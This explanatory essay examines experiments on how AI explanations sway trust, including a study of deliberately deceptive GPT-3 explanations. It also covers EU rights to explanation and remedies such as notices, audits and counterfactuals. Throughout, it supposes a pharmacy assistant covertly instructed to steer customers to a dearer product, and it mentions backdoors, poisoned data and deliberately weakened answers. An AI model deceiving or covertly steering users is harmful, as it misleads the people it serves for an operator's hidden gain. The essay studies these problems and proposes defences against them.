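Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions were to be right. Each participant saw 40 answers. The researchers calculated how often people had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 59% to 60%, while the probabilities that the models had assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%. Those probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt that participants couldn't get from the explanations.

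The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically of 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which in turn made them more confident than a bare statement of the model's confidence. The extra length didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference small enough to be chance. An operator could use long explanations to make weak answers more convincing, and would also earn more from those answers if it charges by the token.

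Companies have since replaced the models in this study. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so a reader who trusts every answer will be right more often, but she will be no better at recognising the remaining mistakes.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested explanations meant to mislead. Their 1,192 American participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then read an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Roughly half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

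| Deceptive feedback on headlines | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | Up 0.71 points | Down 1.72 points |
| Further change when a reason came with it | Up 0.32 points | Down 0.72 points |

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings of headlines by about 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. That comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance, and the difference may arise because people who already doubt a false headline have little room to change their rating when an honest system agrees with them. One of the published trivia examples also mislabels the correct statement that flight recorders are orange as the deception.

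People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading one. But belief in false headlines was about 0.35 points lower when the reason given didn't support the verdict. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This would not help the pharmacy's customer, because a valid argument for the house brand can still leave out the instruction.

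### When explanations helped

Explanations help people more when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 on five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. People copied fewer of the AI's mistakes when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. Anyone can see whether a route drawn on a maze runs through a wall, but a paragraph about painkillers is much harder to check.

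In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against its source, though the linked page may not support it, as in the Munich case.

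Plain statements of doubt can help too. Steyvers and colleagues had some explanations begin with "I am not sure" and others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own probabilities, they found that participants judged the answers' reliability better than with ordinary explanations. Participants did no better at answering the exam questions themselves, because they knew when to doubt the model but not what the right answer was. Knowing when to doubt is more useful to someone who can ask an expert, as a pharmacy customer can ask the pharmacist.

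### What European law promises

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If software rejects someone's loan application, for example, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

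In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an Austrian woman had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated credit assessment worked and of its result. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract worth €10 a month because the assessment, by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, found her creditworthiness insufficient. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The court said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, and that the agency couldn't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. It added that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

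Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right, which also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. The current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets people ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's use must also be on the act's high-risk list, which includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Where another EU law already provides the same right, that law applies instead.

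It is less clear when the right takes effect. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed many of the act's rules but not Article 86, so the article's formal start date seems unchanged. However, the rules that determine which of the listed systems count as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. Systems already on the market by that date mostly fall outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, so a lender might avoid the duty for longer by keeping an old system unchanged.

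The GDPR may also change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation.

Neither right is likely to help the pharmacy's customer. The assistant recommends a box of tablets, but she decides whether to buy it, so there is probably no decision about her that the chain would have to explain. The law gives the most help to people whom a system has refused something. Unlike them, a customer whom an assistant has quietly steered doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

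### Intelligible or complete

Before the case reached Luxembourg, the court in Vienna had appointed an expert to list what the credit agency should hand over. The expert asked for the formula, the value the agency had given the woman on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. A specialist could have tested the score with this material, but most customers could not have used it.

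The short explanation that the Court of Justice described has the opposite weakness. The woman could easily understand that a higher income would have changed the result, but she couldn't check whether this was true. That mattered in her case because what the agency had told her didn't match the result it sent to the phone company.

The judges dealt with part of this problem when they considered trade secrets. A company that wants to protect a secret must still give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the customer may see. The customer can then get an explanation she understands while someone with legal powers has the details. But the judges asked the authority to weigh secrecy against access, not to check that the explanation is accurate.

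A lender that used a language model would have no short formula to hand over. It could still process the same application many times with a different income and report how often the decision changed.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, proposes judging such explanations by whether they enable people to complain. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse. BEUC campaigns for consumers, so its support for new duties is unsurprising, but its test is better than asking whether customers found a text clear. One sentence telling someone that their file contains the wrong address would be more useful for a complaint than a well-written description of how language models work.

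### Help for people who cannot inspect a model

| Remedy | Helps most against | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what change would alter a decision | Errors and unfairness in the use of someone's own data | The cause is an instruction the company doesn't mention |
| Notice in use | Hidden instructions, advertising and deliberately weakened answers | The operator lies, or doesn't know, as with poisoned data |
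| Human review | A wrong decision about one person | The reviewer defers to the model or can't see its instructions |
| Layered explanation | Summaries that leave out something important | Nobody checks the detailed layers |
| Independent experts | Model substitution, padded bills, backdoors and secret loyalties | The experts lack access or depend on the company |

A statement of what change would alter a decision is called a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a phone company calculates a score like this, with invented numbers:

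score = 3 × years in job + 2 × years at address − 6 × unpaid bills

Suppose a company gives applicants three points for each year in their job and two for each year at their address, subtracts six for each unpaid bill, and accepts anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with three years in her job, two years at her address and one unpaid bill scores 7, so the company refuses her. She would have passed with one more year in her job, two more years at her address or no unpaid bill. If the company mentions only her job, she will probably wait a year. If it mentions the bill, she may realise that she never had one and get the mistake corrected that week. A rule that lets the company choose which of the three to mention therefore gives her little protection, because all three are true but only the last exposes the error. A better rule would require the company to list the data it used and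 every change that would have reversed the decision on its own.

The pharmacy's customer would learn of the chain's instruction from notice in use, without having to ask. A counterfactual about her own data would not reveal it. The notice should be specific and appear next to the recommendation, because people will soon stop reading a vague warning that appears under every answer, as they do with cookie banners. It also has to give her something to do, so the chain could add a button that shows the cheapest packet with the same active ingredient. She then wouldn't need to work out how much to discount the advice, which people in the coin-jar experiment did badly.

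The GDPR also gives people a right to human intervention in many of the automated decisions it permits. How useful this is depends on the human. In the exam experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. They were laypeople facing difficult questions, so a trained reviewer should do better, but only with information beyond the model's output. A reviewer who can phone the applicant and ask about an unpaid bill may correct the decision, but one who sees only the score and the model's fluent reasons for it will probably approve the decision and may take the blame if it was wrong.

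A layered explanation puts a short statement first and more detail behind it. European data protection regulators have recommended this format for privacy notices since the 2000s. The pharmacy's customer would see one sentence in the chat, a linked page would contain the full instruction and its measured effect, and a regulator could obtain the prompts and logs. Most people would read only the sentence, so the chain has a reason to keep awkward facts on the linked page. The format works only if someone regularly compares the layers and can penalise the chain for leaving out of the sentence anything that would have changed customers' choices.

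### Deciding whom to trust

All of these remedies except the last require effort from the customer, and most customers have more important uses for their time than studying their pharmacy's software. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill addressed the general problem, objecting to the assumption that more openness leads to more trust. She argued that publication reduces secrecy but people can still deceive, and a flood of information can make it harder to tell who is deceiving. In her view, people need further information less than they need usable ways to judge whether a particular person or institution deserves their trust.

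In a later talk in 2013, she said to look for competence, honesty and reliability. She argued that trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake, so the aim should not be more trust in general. The experiments support this view. Long explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while a well-matched "I am not sure" helped people trust the right ones.

A customer can't judge a language model's honesty by reading its answers, but she can learn whether anyone independent has examined it. People already use this kind of indirect evidence when they trust a pharmacist who has a licence. Experts can also look for exploits that no explanation to a customer would reveal, such as a substituted model or a backdoor. Before relying on these experts, she needs understandable answers to four questions: who chose them, who paid them, what they were allowed to see, and whether they could publish unfavourable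 findings. The assessors now working inside AI companies answer some of these questions better than others.

In her 2013 talk, O'Neill gave the example of a shop that took back socks without asking questions. She trusted it because it had made itself vulnerable to her. The pharmacy chain could do something similar by promising to refund customers several times the price difference if an independent auditor finds an undisclosed instruction that steered them to a more expensive product. Customers wouldn't need to understand the model or the audit to see that this promise would cost a cheating chain a lot of money. The auditor would still have to find the instruction, and would need access to the prompts to do so.
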